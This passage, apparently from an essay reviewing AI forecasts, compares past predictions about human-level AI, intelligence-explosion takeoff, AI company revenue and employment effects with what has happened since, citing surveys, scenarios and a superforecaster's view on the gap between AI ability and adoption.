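The record on feasibility supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky more than their critics. Sceptics have repeatedly named tasks that machines could not do, and machines have later done them. Forecasters have also usually underestimated the chance of rapid progress. The panel's date of 2050 therefore deserves somewhat less weight, but how much less is unclear, because a test of mathematics or programming is easier to master than all the tasks in a profession, and the early enthusiasts' dates for human-level AI were wrong by decades.

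Nobody has much of a track record in forecasting takeoff. In 2009, an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were more open to it, giving about an even chance that the argument for one is broadly correct. But they gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of being able to do every task, and 60 per cent within thirty. No event has yet settled any of these forecasts. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) examined in more detail how progress might speed up if AI took over AI research, but it was a pilot with only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. *AI 2027* is the best-known dated scenario of a takeoff. Its writers estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described,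 but the events they can check so far come before the takeoff itself.

Forecasts of AI's diffusion were too low on revenue but too high on public concern about technology. Epoch AI's forecasters expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Forecasters expected 2 per cent of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

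Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. They grow faster than companies can put them to use, because companies have to deal with regulations city by city. Hinton overlooked this gap between ability and use in his mistaken forecast about radiologists. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to order and take responsibility for the result.
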